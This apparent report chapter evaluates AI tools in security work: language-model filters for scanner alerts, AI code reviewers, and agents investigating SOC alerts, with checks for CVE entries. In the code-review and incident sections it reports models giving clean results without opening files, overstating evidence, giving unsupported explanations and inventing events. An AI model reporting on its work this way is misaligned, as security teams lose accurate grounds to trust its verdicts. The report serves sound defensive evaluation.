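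An exploit script can report failure even when its attack works. Chen ran a test for Log4Shell, a severe flaw from 2021 in a common logging library. The attack succeeded, but the script reported a failure because it checked for a file that the attack never created. In the 30 cases that Chen also ran on fixed software, the scripts' built-in checks missed four of the ten genuine successes. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

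None of these sources documents a break-in that resulted from a false "not vulnerable" result. Davidson and Trend Micro both warn of the danger, but how much harm it has caused is unknown.

### Checking an entry

A defender can start with the quick checks and leave the exploit until last:

1. Look up the CVE number in the public catalogue. If there is no record, look again after three days. If the entry is rejected or disputed, read the explanation.
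2. Compare the entry with the report, alert or exploit that cited it. The product, the faulty component and the method of attack should all match.
3. Read the supplier's advisory and take the affected versions from there. Trend Micro's article recommends upgrading to React 19.0.0 or later, but its own list of affected packages includes version 19.0.0.
4. If the supplier has published nothing, check that the function or file named in the entry exists, and ask the supplier about it.
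5. Find out whether the organisation runs an affected version and uses the faulty feature. Linux distributors often repair an old version without adopting the new version number, so consult their security pages as well.
6. Test an exploit only on an isolated machine. Run it first on a copy known to be vulnerable, where it should work, and then on a fixed copy, where it should fail. Only an exploit that passes both tests can reveal anything about the organisation's own system.

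The isolation matters because some public exploits attack the person who runs them. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026) describes a series of such exploits on GitHub that installed a backdoor on security researchers' computers.

Not every entry needs all six checks. If the supplier confirms a serious flaw and the update is easy to install, updating is quicker and safer than testing. During React2Shell, even good scanners could not establish whether a system was vulnerable, because some hosting companies had added protections that shielded outdated versions. Davidson advised anyone in doubt to patch.

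## Filtering scanner alerts with a language model

A CVE describes a flaw that someone has already reported. To look for unknown flaws in its own code, an organisation usually starts with *static analysis*, in which a program searches source code without running it. Static analysers produce so many false alarms that developers often stop trusting them, so vendors now offer language-model tools that read the alerts first and dismiss those that look harmless.

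### From alert to verdict

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of 2,740 small Java test programs, about half of which contain a deliberate flaw. The program stores user input under one key of a lookup table and a fixed, harmless string under another. It then retrieves the harmless string and inserts it into an operating system command.

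The analysers CodeQL and Semgrep look for paths from outside data entering a program to operations that are dangerous with such data. Here they detect that the user's text goes into the table and that something from the table reaches the command. They don't track which key the program uses, so both report command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run their own commands. The alert gives the rule, file and line, and may list the steps along the path.

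Filtering software then sends the alert and some of the code to a language model and asks whether the flaw is real. The model answers yes or no, or gives a score. People review the alerts it keeps and may never look at the others. In this example, the model should dismiss the alert because the user's text never reaches the command.

A filter's performance depends on the share of false alarms it removes and the share of real flaws it wrongly dismisses. Published scores can be confusing because several studies treat a false alarm as the "positive" result. In those studies, "recall" is the share of false alarms the filter removes, so a filter that dismisses every alert, including all the real flaws, would score 100 per cent.

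### Missing context

Studies differ in how much the model gets to read. In *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave the model the whole source file and the analyser's description of the problem. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) gave the model the path CodeQL had found, the code along it, and 10 to 20 rules for judging that type of flaw. Xiong and Zhang used agents, which let a model open files and search the project over several steps.

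A language model may fail to dismiss a false alarm if it lacks a relevant file. One OWASP program reads the name of its encryption method from a settings file, with a weak method as the fallback. Claude Sonnet 4 was given only the program and called the flaw real. When the same model ran as an agent, it opened the settings file, found a stronger method and dismissed the alert.

Missing context can also cause a model to miss a real flaw. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested AI tools that search whole projects instead of filtering alerts, but these tools also have to judge whether suspicious code contains a real flaw. In a Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserved memory by calling `nlmsg_new` and returned without releasing it. The coding agents Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) both missed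 the leak because neither had recognized that `nlmsg_new` reserves memory. When given a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, Codex found 45 of 50 known leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40.

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of 5,896 false positives from AI tools and conventional analysers. In 63 per cent, the tool had misclassified a harmless point in the code as dangerous, for example by treating a variable as possibly empty when it could not be. In 15 per cent, it had not followed the code far enough into other functions. Claude Code, for instance, reported a memory leak in a Linux function that returned early, although its caller released the memory. In another 9 per cent, the tool had missed a safeguard, such as an input check. Codex assigned most of these causes, and human reviewers agreed with 88 per cent of the 425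 they checked.

Giving the model more code does not necessarily help it recognize false alarms. On 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, Xiong and Zhang's best agent removed 21 of 22 false alarms, while the same model with a single prompt removed eight. When they put the files the agent had opened into a single prompt, the model still removed only eight, so the agent's advantage seems to come from searching step by step. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were only reports of an unused variable, which a text search can disprove, so the result shows little about harder security questions.

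### False alarms removed and real flaws lost

The table also includes a test by Feiglin and Dar, who mixed 299 published vulnerabilities with 2,438 Semgrep findings that they presumed to be false. Some counts are calculated from the percentages in the studies.

| Study and test | Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues, OWASP | GPT-4o | 80 of 128 (63%) | 0 of 275 |
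| Wagner and colleagues, one real project | Phi-4 | 22 of 65 (34%) | 0 of 49 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, seven real projects | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, same projects | gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 (94%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP | Claude Sonnet 4 | About 94% of 1,303 | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects | GPT-5 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
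| Xiong and Zhang, same Java projects | DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Feiglin and Dar, many languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 65% of 2,438 | About 42% of 299 |

These models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their rates are not estimates for current models. The best results on real code also come from very few flaws. A model that lost none of 23 flaws could still have a true loss rate of up to about 15 per cent.

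GPT-5 filtered out none of the real flaws in one study and two-thirds of them in another. The studies used different prompts, projects and methods of deciding which flaws were real, so nobody can tell from these results which difference mattered most. A team can't assume that the share of real flaws a model filters out in one study will be the same for the team's own alerts.

Changing only the prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared their full prompt with a basic one on the seven real projects, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. With the full prompt, GPT-5's score rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.62 to 0.37. The full prompt added the data path, the rules and a checklist together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped GPT-5. The data path may have mattered more than the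 rules, since Wagner and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding general information about the flaw type, though they tested that only with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Which real flaws the filters dismiss

The 314 real flaws that Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed in the OWASP test were mostly of a few types.

| Type of flaw | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser) | 0.4% |
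| SQL injection (an attacker changes a database query) | 1% |
| Command injection | 2% |
| Cookie sent without requiring encryption | 50% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Trust boundary violation (unchecked data stored where the program expects trusted data) | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four types made up 27 per cent of the real flaws in the test but about 92 per cent of those the agent lost.

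For an injection flaw, the model has to determine whether user data reaches a dangerous operation, which the code usually shows. Whether an alert about weak hashing is correct depends on what the program uses the hash for and which rules the organisation follows. Xiong and Zhang found that the agent sometimes dismissed such alerts as mere advice on good practice, or assumed a protection that did not exist. AI tools used at curl made the opposite error, too often calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. In both cases, the model lacked a clear rule for what counts as a vulnerability.

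The agents also kept some false alarms about weak encryption because the test programs showed internal error details to the user. Showing such details can be a real weakness, but it is not the one in the alert. DeepSeek Chat made this kind of mistake so often that it removed slightly fewer false alarms as an agent than with a single prompt.

### How a good headline figure can hide lost flaws

In the summary of their paper, Xiong and Zhang report that agents identified up to 93.3 per cent of false alarms in real Java projects. That figure comes from the GPT-5 result in the table, where the agent dismissed 40 of 48 alerts, including 12 of the 18 real flaws. Xiong and Zhang report these missed flaws in the results section and warn against automatic dismissal, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would not know that the agent had dismissed real flaws.

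The F1 score does not reveal the problem either. GPT-5 scored 80 per cent despite losing two-thirds of the real flaws, while DeepSeek Chat, which lost none, scored 56. A team choosing between them by F1 would have picked GPT-5. A filter that dismissed all 48 alerts unread would have scored 77.

Accuracy can be even more misleading when real flaws are rare. In Feiglin and Dar's test, Llama 4 Maverick was the most accurate model, at 68 per cent, but it dismissed 76 per cent of the real flaws. On the test's main measure, which accounts for this rarity, it did slightly worse than guessing.

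Switching to a newer language model can reduce false alerts but cause a tool to miss more real flaws. Li and colleagues tested IRIS, which uses a language model to choose which functions CodeQL tracks and then to dismiss implausible alerts. When they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4, the warnings on 12 current Java projects fell from 2,789 to 268, and the estimated share of false ones fell from 98 to 79 per cent. But in a separate test on 105 known flaws, IRIS found 33 with GPT-5.4, compared with 43 with GPT-4. Since the model does both jobs, the drop may have come from choosing the wrong functions as well as from dismissing real alerts.

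General coding agents also differed, with Codex missing more flaws than Claude Code but raising fewer false alarms. Of the study's 265 known flaws, Codex found 165 and Claude Code 192. On 24 current projects, nine of Codex's 44 warnings were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex judged which warnings were false, including its own. People checked a sample of 621 of these judgements and agreed with 94 per cent. The sampling rule should have covered all 44 of Codex's warnings, so favouritism towards its own warnings probably doesn't explain the gap.

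### Choosing the threshold

Wagner and colleagues tried to remove false alarms without dismissing any real flaws. Their models scored each alert from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly real), and the filter dismissed alerts that scored below a chosen threshold. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the OWASP test, combining five runs per alert.

| Dismiss alerts scoring below | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
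|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0% |
| 3 | 72% | 0% |
| 6 | 78% | 0% |
| 8 | 82% | 4% |
| 9 | 86% | 12% |

These percentages are averages over the flaw types, and each type counts equally however few alerts it has. The figure for a threshold of 6 is therefore 78 per cent, although that threshold removed only 80 of the 128 false alarms (63 per cent). In this test, raising the threshold as far as 6 saved work without losing any real flaws. Going from 6 to 9 removed another 8 per cent of false alarms but lost 12 per cent of the real flaws.

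The researchers could tell that a threshold of 6 was safe only because they already knew which alerts were real. The safe limit varied by model (2 for Phi-4 and 3 for Qwen2.5-32B) and with the code being scanned. On the real project, GPT-4o filtered out a real flaw even at its best threshold, 2. A team that had kept the benchmark's threshold of 6 would have lost at least that flaw.

If a team can estimate its costs, it can calculate when a dismissal is worthwhile. Dismissing an alert saves money on average if

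*p*·*L* < *c*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the average loss from missing a real flaw, and *c* is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $36, as in Contrast Security's estimate, and 50 of 1,000 alerts are real. A filter with the error rates of Xiong and Zhang's agent on OWASP would dismiss about 900 alerts, including 11 real ones, so *p* is about 1.2 per cent for a dismissed alert. Ignoring all 900 pays off only if a missed flaw costs less than about $2,900 on average.

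That limit depends on the type of flaw. If the filter removed as many false alarms as before but lost only 1 per cent of real flaws, as it did for SQL injection, the limit would rise to about $59,000. At the 85 per cent loss rate for weak hashing, it would fall to about $800. So a team might reasonably let this filter dismiss SQL injection alerts but have people read every alert about hashing. The team has to find *p* by checking how many of its own alerts with a given score were real, because a model's score of 2 out of 10 does not mean a 20 per cent chance that the flaw is real.

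### How far to trust the benchmarks

In *Chasing Shadows*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. They looked for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only about 16 per cent of the pitfalls found in them.

One pitfall is data leakage, where a model has seen the test material in training. It definitely or probably affected 47 of the 72 papers. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues added 20 per cent of the test data to the training data of a small code model, and its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The experiment does not measure how much a large model gains from having a public benchmark in its training data.

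The OWASP Benchmark is public, so models may have seen its answers in training. To test this, Xiong and Zhang gave their models only the names of the test files and asked which contained flaws. The models were right about half the time, so they had apparently not memorised the answer key. They could still have learned the benchmark's recurring tricks or used clues in the code, such as harmless values called "safe" and "moresafe". Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was 0.91 on OWASP but only 0.37 on real projects, where it dismissed no real flaws but removed only eight of 35 false alarms.

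Wrong labels are harder to detect. Evertz and colleagues looked for labels that a model had assigned and nobody had properly checked, and found or suspected them in 15 papers. Some filtering studies instead base their labels on published vulnerabilities. Feiglin and Dar presume that a Semgrep finding is false if it doesn't match the published vulnerability, and Iranmanesh and colleagues label an alert by comparing it with the published fix. If an alert points to a real flaw that nobody has reported, a filter that dismisses it is scored as correct. Careful human labelling also leaves some doubt. The two people who labelled Xiong and Zhang's 50 C and C++ alerts initially disagreed on seven.

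A model can also score well by using features unrelated to security. In the *ZeroFalse* test, two of the seven projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real flaws. A rule that dismissed every alert from those two projects would have had an F1 score of 0.91, better than eight of the ten models. There is no evidence that the models used this shortcut, but the test could not have detected it.

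Feiglin and Dar checked for shortcuts by training simple text classifiers to distinguish the published vulnerabilities from the Semgrep findings. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifier scored 0.26 on a quarter of the data. The researchers considered this success limited and found it reassuring. But their best agent scored only 0.15 on the full set, so a classifier that could not follow the code apparently did better than every agent they tested.

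Truncated context, where part of the input is cut off because it is too long for the model, definitely or probably affected 24 of the 72 papers. About 49 per cent of vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read), a common limit in older models. Newer models accept far more, so they rarely cut off a single function. Whole projects can still be too large, so a person or a tool has to select the relevant files.

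The most common pitfall, found in 53 papers, was failing to identify the exact version of the model. Evertz and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family on hateful posts, and the models caught between 41 and 82 per cent of them. They did not test security alerts, but a provider's update could similarly change a filter's loss rate without changing the model's name. A team would then have to retest its threshold.

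## AI code review and what a clean result means

Unlike a filtering tool, which starts from an alert that points to a line of code, an AI code reviewer has to find the flaw itself in code that a programmer wants to add to a project. The programmer usually proposes the change as a *pull request*, which shows the lines to add and remove (the *diff*) along with a title and description. The AI model reads these, opens other files if needed, and returns a list of findings, which may be empty. Some products also approve or block the change. The team then decides whether to merge the change into the main code.

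*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes the reviewer that Airbnb runs on its pull requests. It can read files, list folders and search for filenames, for up to 60 rounds. Its instructions limit it to problems that the change introduces, exclude findings with a confidence below 0.7, and tell it that missing a theoretical problem is better than raising a false alarm. The instructions for searching existing code are broader and require the model to list every point where outside data enters, follow that data to dangerous operations and check that each entry point has working access control.

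The task is narrow because programmers lose trust in a reviewer that complains about flaws they did not introduce. But the diff may not show what makes a change dangerous. Suppose a contributor to the image library from the first section changes one line to cut comments to 1,000 bytes instead of 255. A function in another file still copies the comment into a 256-byte area of memory, so the change creates an overflow. A reviewer that never opens the other file will probably miss it.

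### Two tests from 2025

In early 2025, the review feature in GitHub's Copilot found almost no security flaws. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) submitted pull requests containing code with known vulnerabilities from seven collections. Copilot produced fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. In a deliberately flawed version of the network tool Wireshark, it reviewed 878 of 898 files and made no comments. Pull requests are rarely that large, but Copilot also missed textbook flaws in pull requests of about ten files. The feature was still a preview, so these results are weak evidence about today's version.

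Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of Claude Code (using Sonnet 4) and Codex (using o4-mini) on 11 Python web applications. The company's researchers asked each agent to look for one type of flaw at a time and checked all 445 findings by hand. Of Claude Code's 330 findings, 46 (14 per cent) were real vulnerabilities, as were 21 of Codex's 115 (18 per cent).

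These figures come from searches of whole applications, not reviews of changes. The prompt also included a statement that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities of the type the agents were looking for, which probably encouraged weak findings. Semgrep sells a competing scanner and argues on its page that agents need the kind of conventional analysis it offers. The company had not yet named the applications because their developers were still dealing with the flaws, so outsiders could not recheck the counts.

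The researchers could not measure how many flaws went undetected, but a side experiment offers limited evidence. They ran Claude Code's `/security-review` command, which Anthropic designed for pull requests, on three of the applications, and it found one flaw in total. In one of those three, Claude Code had found ten real cases of a missing ownership check when the researchers asked it to look only for that type of flaw.

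### Results for newer models

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 real changes to nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a vulnerability. The models received the diff, the commit message and the project's files, and got credit only if they explained the cause of the flaw. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used 40 pull requests that had introduced vulnerabilities at Airbnb. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) again covers searches of whole projects.

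| Test | Model or product | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 265 changes | Grok 4.6 | 78% |
| Same changes | GPT-6 sol | 76% |
| Same changes | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
| Same changes | GPT-5.6 sol | 56% |
| Same changes | MiniMax M3 | 32% |
| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 40 changes | GPT-5.5 | 52% |
| Same changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
| Same changes | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% |
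| Chen and colleagues, 31 changes | CodeRabbit | 52% |
| Semgrep, whole projects | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% |
| Same projects | GPT-5.5 | 9% |

Newer models can be much better at finding flaws in code. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Even so, 23 of the 265 flaws were missed by all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested. The models found about three-quarters of memory errors but only about half of logic errors.

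The figures for whole projects are probably low because models have difficulty knowing where to look. A diff directs the model to the right part of the code, whereas Semgrep reports that models searching a whole project overlook up to 90 per cent of the places where a web application accepts requests. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave models a list of files to start from in existing code, GPT-5.5 found 61 per cent of 49 known vulnerabilities, Sonnet 4.6 found 71 per cent and Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent. Semgrep's own product uses conventional analysis to list the places to check, then passes them to Opus 4.8 one at a time. Even so, it found only 44 per cent of the flaws by the company's count.

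Both models had a precision of about 70 per cent in Semgrep's 2026 test. That is far above the 14 and 18 per cent measured in 2025, but the models, projects and prompts had all changed.

### Wrong explanations and false alarms

In 68 per cent of the misses that Yang and colleagues examined, the model had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In one case, after a nine-line change, curl kept a pointer to memory that it would later release. All eight models commented on the file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described an ordinary logic error.

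A correct decision to block a change can hide a missed flaw. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 vulnerable pull requests but identified the real flaw in only 16. It did worst when the flaw was a missing check, blocking 9 of 14 such changes and identifying the flaw in 3. In the seven cases where the decisive evidence was outside the changed files, CodeRabbit never identified the flaw.

One of these changes let a user resume a saved session from someone else's project. CodeRabbit blocked it because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. If the developer fixes the display and asks for another review, CodeRabbit may lift the block while the flaw remains. Chen and colleagues also present their own reviewer, PRGuard. It had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws, so the test is not a neutral comparison of the two products.

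There is less evidence on false alarms. CodeRabbit blocked none of six corrected pull requests, and PRGuard blocked four or five of 50, depending on the model. Findings that do not block a change are more common. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on single C functions from 435 known vulnerabilities, before and after the fix. Depending on the prompt, the model found 25 to 29 per cent of the flaws and reported something in 37 to 52 per cent of the fixed versions. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws. Walker works for ZeroPath, which also sells a scanner.

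### How much a clean result is worth

A reviewer can miss a flaw and still report something else, so the miss rate does not show how often a vulnerable change gets a clean result. The published figures imply that, at Airbnb, GPT-5.5 returned an empty report for about 35 per cent of the 40 vulnerable pull requests, Sonnet 4.6 for about half and Opus 4.7 for about 70 per cent.

Suppose 5 per cent of a team's changes contain a vulnerability, and the AI reviewer gives a clean result for 90 per cent of the harmless ones. A clean result from GPT-5.5 would then lower the chance that a change is vulnerable from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, while one from Opus 4.7 would lower it only to about 4 per cent.

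Clean results were much rarer in the larger test. Opus 5.5 reported nothing for only six of the 265 vulnerable changes, so a clean result from it should be stronger evidence that a change is safe. But the study's figures suggest the models also reported something on roughly four in five of the corrected changes. A team using such a reviewer would seldom see a clean result and would have many findings to read.

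Stricter filtering produces more clean results but makes each one less reassuring. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol inside Codex Security, OpenAI's add-on for security reviews, vulnerable changes with an empty report rose from 41 to 72, and flaws found fell from 148 to 126. Anthropic's equivalent raised the share of flaws that Opus 5.5 found by about 8 percentage points, but it cost roughly ten times as much and produced more findings to read.

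### Why a reviewer reports nothing

A model sometimes reports no problems after barely examining the code. In 12 of the 40 Airbnb reviews, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening any files. These were mostly reviews of small diffs, such as a one-line parameter change or a new setting, where missing permission checks often occur. The change to the image library's comment limit would look just as minor. In 2025, Copilot skipped some files, including the one that sets an Android app's permissions, because it did not support the format. GitHub's chat assistant found vulnerabilities in the same file when the researchers asked it to.

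In other cases the code doesn't contain the information a model needs, such as whether the company treats a certain customer field as confidential, or whether someone published a CVE last week for a library the program uses. All three models at Airbnb consistently missed both kinds of flaw. They also missed flaws in business rules and flaws that let attackers exhaust a system's resources, perhaps because both the models and the prompt focused on permissions.

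A model may also read a dangerous line of code without recognising the danger. In three tests, GPT-5.5 opened a file that used SnakeYAML, a library for reading structured text, in a way that can let an attacker run code, and it reported nothing each time. Sonnet 4.6 found this flaw reliably, but when it examined code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user, it described the code only as unconventional programming.

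A model instructed to avoid noise may also leave out a flaw it suspects if it can't confirm every step. A developer who reads "no issues found" can't tell which of these things happened. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri could tell because they had recorded every file the models opened.

### Six curl flaws after other scans found none

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more problems in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE, which sells AI code scanning, then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports, six of which became CVEs (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*).

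curl's official list, *CVEs*, supports the main claim. It contains all six entries, published on 2 September and rated low. The flaws affected every version up to the last one before the fixes, and two dated back to versions from 2015, so they were in the code when the other scans found nothing. The list does not name the finders, so the attribution relies on AISLE's account. According to AISLE, one of the other 23 reports was a false positive and the rest described ordinary bugs.

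The title is less fair to the other tools. They returned empty lists after curl had fixed what earlier scans had found, including the vulnerability Mythos reported in May. AISLE's own earlier scans had apparently missed these six flaws too, since all six were already in the code when it announced other curl vulnerabilities in June. In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found the high-severity use-after-free. Unless that faulty code was new, AISLE's August scan had missed a worse flaw than any it reported.

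Nobody has published the prompts, settings or computing budgets behind these scans, so the case can't show which system is best. But it is a clear example of false reassurance, because at least two leading tools had nothing left to report on code that contained six more vulnerabilities.

### How surrounding text shifts a verdict

An AI reviewer's verdict also depends on the text that accompanies the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same functions with different accompanying text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the text said an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it said the analysis had marked the code safe. But it also flagged 32 points more of the corrected functions, so the stated verdict made the model more likely to flag functions of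 both kinds without making it better at telling them apart.

GPT-5.2 moved the other way, and the share of vulnerable functions it flagged was 9 points lower after a "vulnerable" verdict. Descriptions of the author also shifted judgements in different directions for different models. A team therefore can't correct for the effect with a single adjustment.

The wording of the task had the most consistent influence. Some prompts stressed that recognising safe code prevents delays, and others that a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach. All eight models flagged more code when warned about breaches. Compared with a neutral prompt, the prompt about delays reduced the share of vulnerable C and C++ functions the models caught by an average of 25 percentage points, while the breach warning made almost no difference. A company that tells its AI reviewer to avoid delaying development may therefore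 get more clean results without having safer code.

The models in this experiment saw single functions and could give only a ten-word explanation. A reviewer that can open files and check claims may be less easily swayed, but Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that models tend to accept a tool's false assurances even when the code they are given shows otherwise. A sensible precaution is to have the model review the code before it sees any earlier verdict. It can then read the author's description as a statement of what the change should do and check the code against it.

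### What a merge rule can infer

An approval means that one model, given certain instructions and the files it happened to open, reported nothing serious enough to block the change. A merge rule can treat the approval as one check among several, but should not let it replace a human review, tests or a scan for vulnerable libraries that the team would otherwise require.

The rule must also distinguish a clean result from a missing one. In Semgrep's 2025 test, 9 of the 66 reports expected from Codex were not in a valid format, and software that counted only valid findings could have recorded those as clean. Files the reviewer skipped should count as unreviewed. If the reviewer blocks a change, someone should check its explanation before treating a later approval as proof that the problem is gone.

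Small changes need particular care because, at Airbnb, they were the ones Opus 4.7 most often approved without opening a file. When a team decides which changes to accept on the AI's approval alone, a rule based on what the code does would be safer than one based on its length. For example, the team could require a person to review any change to permissions, security settings or limits on outside data, even if it is one line long.

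A program can be vulnerable even if each change to it was reviewed separately and approved. One pull request may add vulnerable code behind a disabled feature flag, and a later one may enable the flag. Neither change makes the program exploitable by itself, so a team that reviews every change still has reason to scan the whole codebase periodically.

A team can estimate how often its AI reviewer approves vulnerable code by running the reviewer on old pull requests that introduced known vulnerabilities, as Airbnb did. Airbnb's forty cases were enough to show that GPT-5.5 found more flaws than Opus 4.7, but too few to establish whether a revised prompt helped, even though GPT-5.5's result rose from 52 to 57 per cent with it.

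## Investigating alerts and writing incident reports

If an AI reviewer approves a vulnerable change, the first sign of the mistake may be an alert in a SOC months later. An alert is usually a few lines long, so somebody has to find out what happened around it. Blackard (2026) points out that many AI tools only summarise an alert or offer a single set of observations, while an investigation usually needs more (*From Alert to Evidence*, a paper on AI agents for forensic triage from the security training organisation SANS). An agent can search logs, read the results and search again, but it can make a different mistake at each step.

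| Step | What the model does | Errors it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reads the alert and plans what to check | Treats the alert's label as an established fact |
| Logs | Writes and runs searches | Leaves out a log, or mistakes a failed search for an empty result |
| Hypothesis | Explains the activity and puts events in order | Settles on a harmless explanation too early, invents an event or gets the order wrong |
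| Verdict | Decides whether this is an attack | Dismisses an attack or flags harmless activity |
| Containment | Recommends what to isolate, block or reset | Misses a machine or account, or shuts down a working service |
| Report | Summarises the incident for others | Drops a detail, or names an attacker without enough evidence |

### Logs that the model never reads

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built *SIR-Bench* by replaying 129 patterns from real incidents, with variations, in its own cloud. The test has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless. For each case, security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation should uncover and marked those that do not appear in the alert. AWS then tested its own agent but did not name the model behind it.

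According to the paper, the agent found 41.9 per cent of the facts that required a search in the attack cases. The true average must be lower, because the paper also gives 41.9 per cent for the best of four attack types and 18 to 36 per cent for the others. Weighted by the number of cases, it is about 34 per cent. A program matched the agent's findings to the engineers' list by comparing the wording, so it may have missed some facts that the agent phrased differently.

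The logs available to the agent recorded actions in the cloud account, such as creating a user, but not what programs did inside a server. AWS blames this gap for the lowest result, 18 per cent, which came in cases involving malicious files.

Company networks have similar gaps. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes two graduate students' six months in a company's SOC, where part of their work was to find machines whose monitoring software had stopped reporting or had never been properly installed. A search for recent activity on such a machine can return nothing even if an attacker is using it. According to Rob T. Lee's *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, forensic tools also fail constantly on real evidence, for instance because files are damaged or components are missing.

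An agent may dismiss an alert because a search returned nothing, as most of the agents Tsegai and colleagues tested did.

### Explanations that the evidence does not support

The forensic software company Cyber Triage describes a case in which Claude judged Windows shortcut files harmless without evidence. The files had been created on a different computer, named `co1bld`, which Claude said was a machine Microsoft uses internally to build software. Asked for a source, Claude replied that it had no reliable citation and had relied on what seemed plausible. The company found nothing online to support the claim and kept its rule for flagging such files. The explanation may have been true, but an analyst who accepted it would have dismissed the files based on a guess.

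An agent can also accept an alert's explanation too readily. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested an agent they built for a university SOC on real tickets. One alert warned of a possible SQL injection disguised with the REVERSE function. The agent noted that the traffic matched the detection rule and that VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security scanners, had detections for it. The agent called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the host and blocking the sender.

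The person reviewing the report told the agent to check the traffic itself. The request turned out to be for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The instructions published with the paper tell the agent to inspect traffic and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal, but the paper does not say whether they included this guidance when the agent made the mistake.

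The agent overstated its evidence even in an investigation that the researchers present as a success. Its report called an internet domain a "confirmed" control server for malware, although only 17 of 95 VirusTotal scanners had flagged the domain and none had flagged its IP address. The domain may well have been malicious, since the original alert also linked it to that malware, but the evidence did not confirm this.

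The same investigation shows how a model could get the order of events wrong. One log recorded a connection at 19:23 UTC. Another, showing which device held a particular network address, had an entry at 14:23 US Eastern time. The entries are 20 seconds apart, but a model that didn't account for the time zone would put them five hours apart. Networks reassign addresses, so in another case this mistake could lead investigators to the wrong computer and employee.

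Models also invent events. Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, describes Protocol SIFT, a system that connects Claude Code to more than 200 forensic tools. SANS held a 2026 competition to improve on it, for which 90 incident responders ran 1,775 evaluations of 123 entries (SANS Institute, 2026). Vinay Vobbili, who entered, says the competition brief acknowledged that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than we'd like". A talk summary from Blue Team Con (2026) warns that an organisation misled by such an error may clean up after an event that never happened while the real attacker remains in its network.

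### How often the verdict is right

AWS's agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (3 per cent) and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases (27 per cent). The paper's figures by attack type imply about 100 wrongly flagged cases, so the false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher. At the stated rates, in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the agent would flag about 49 of the 50 real alerts and 253 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about one in six flagged alerts would be real.

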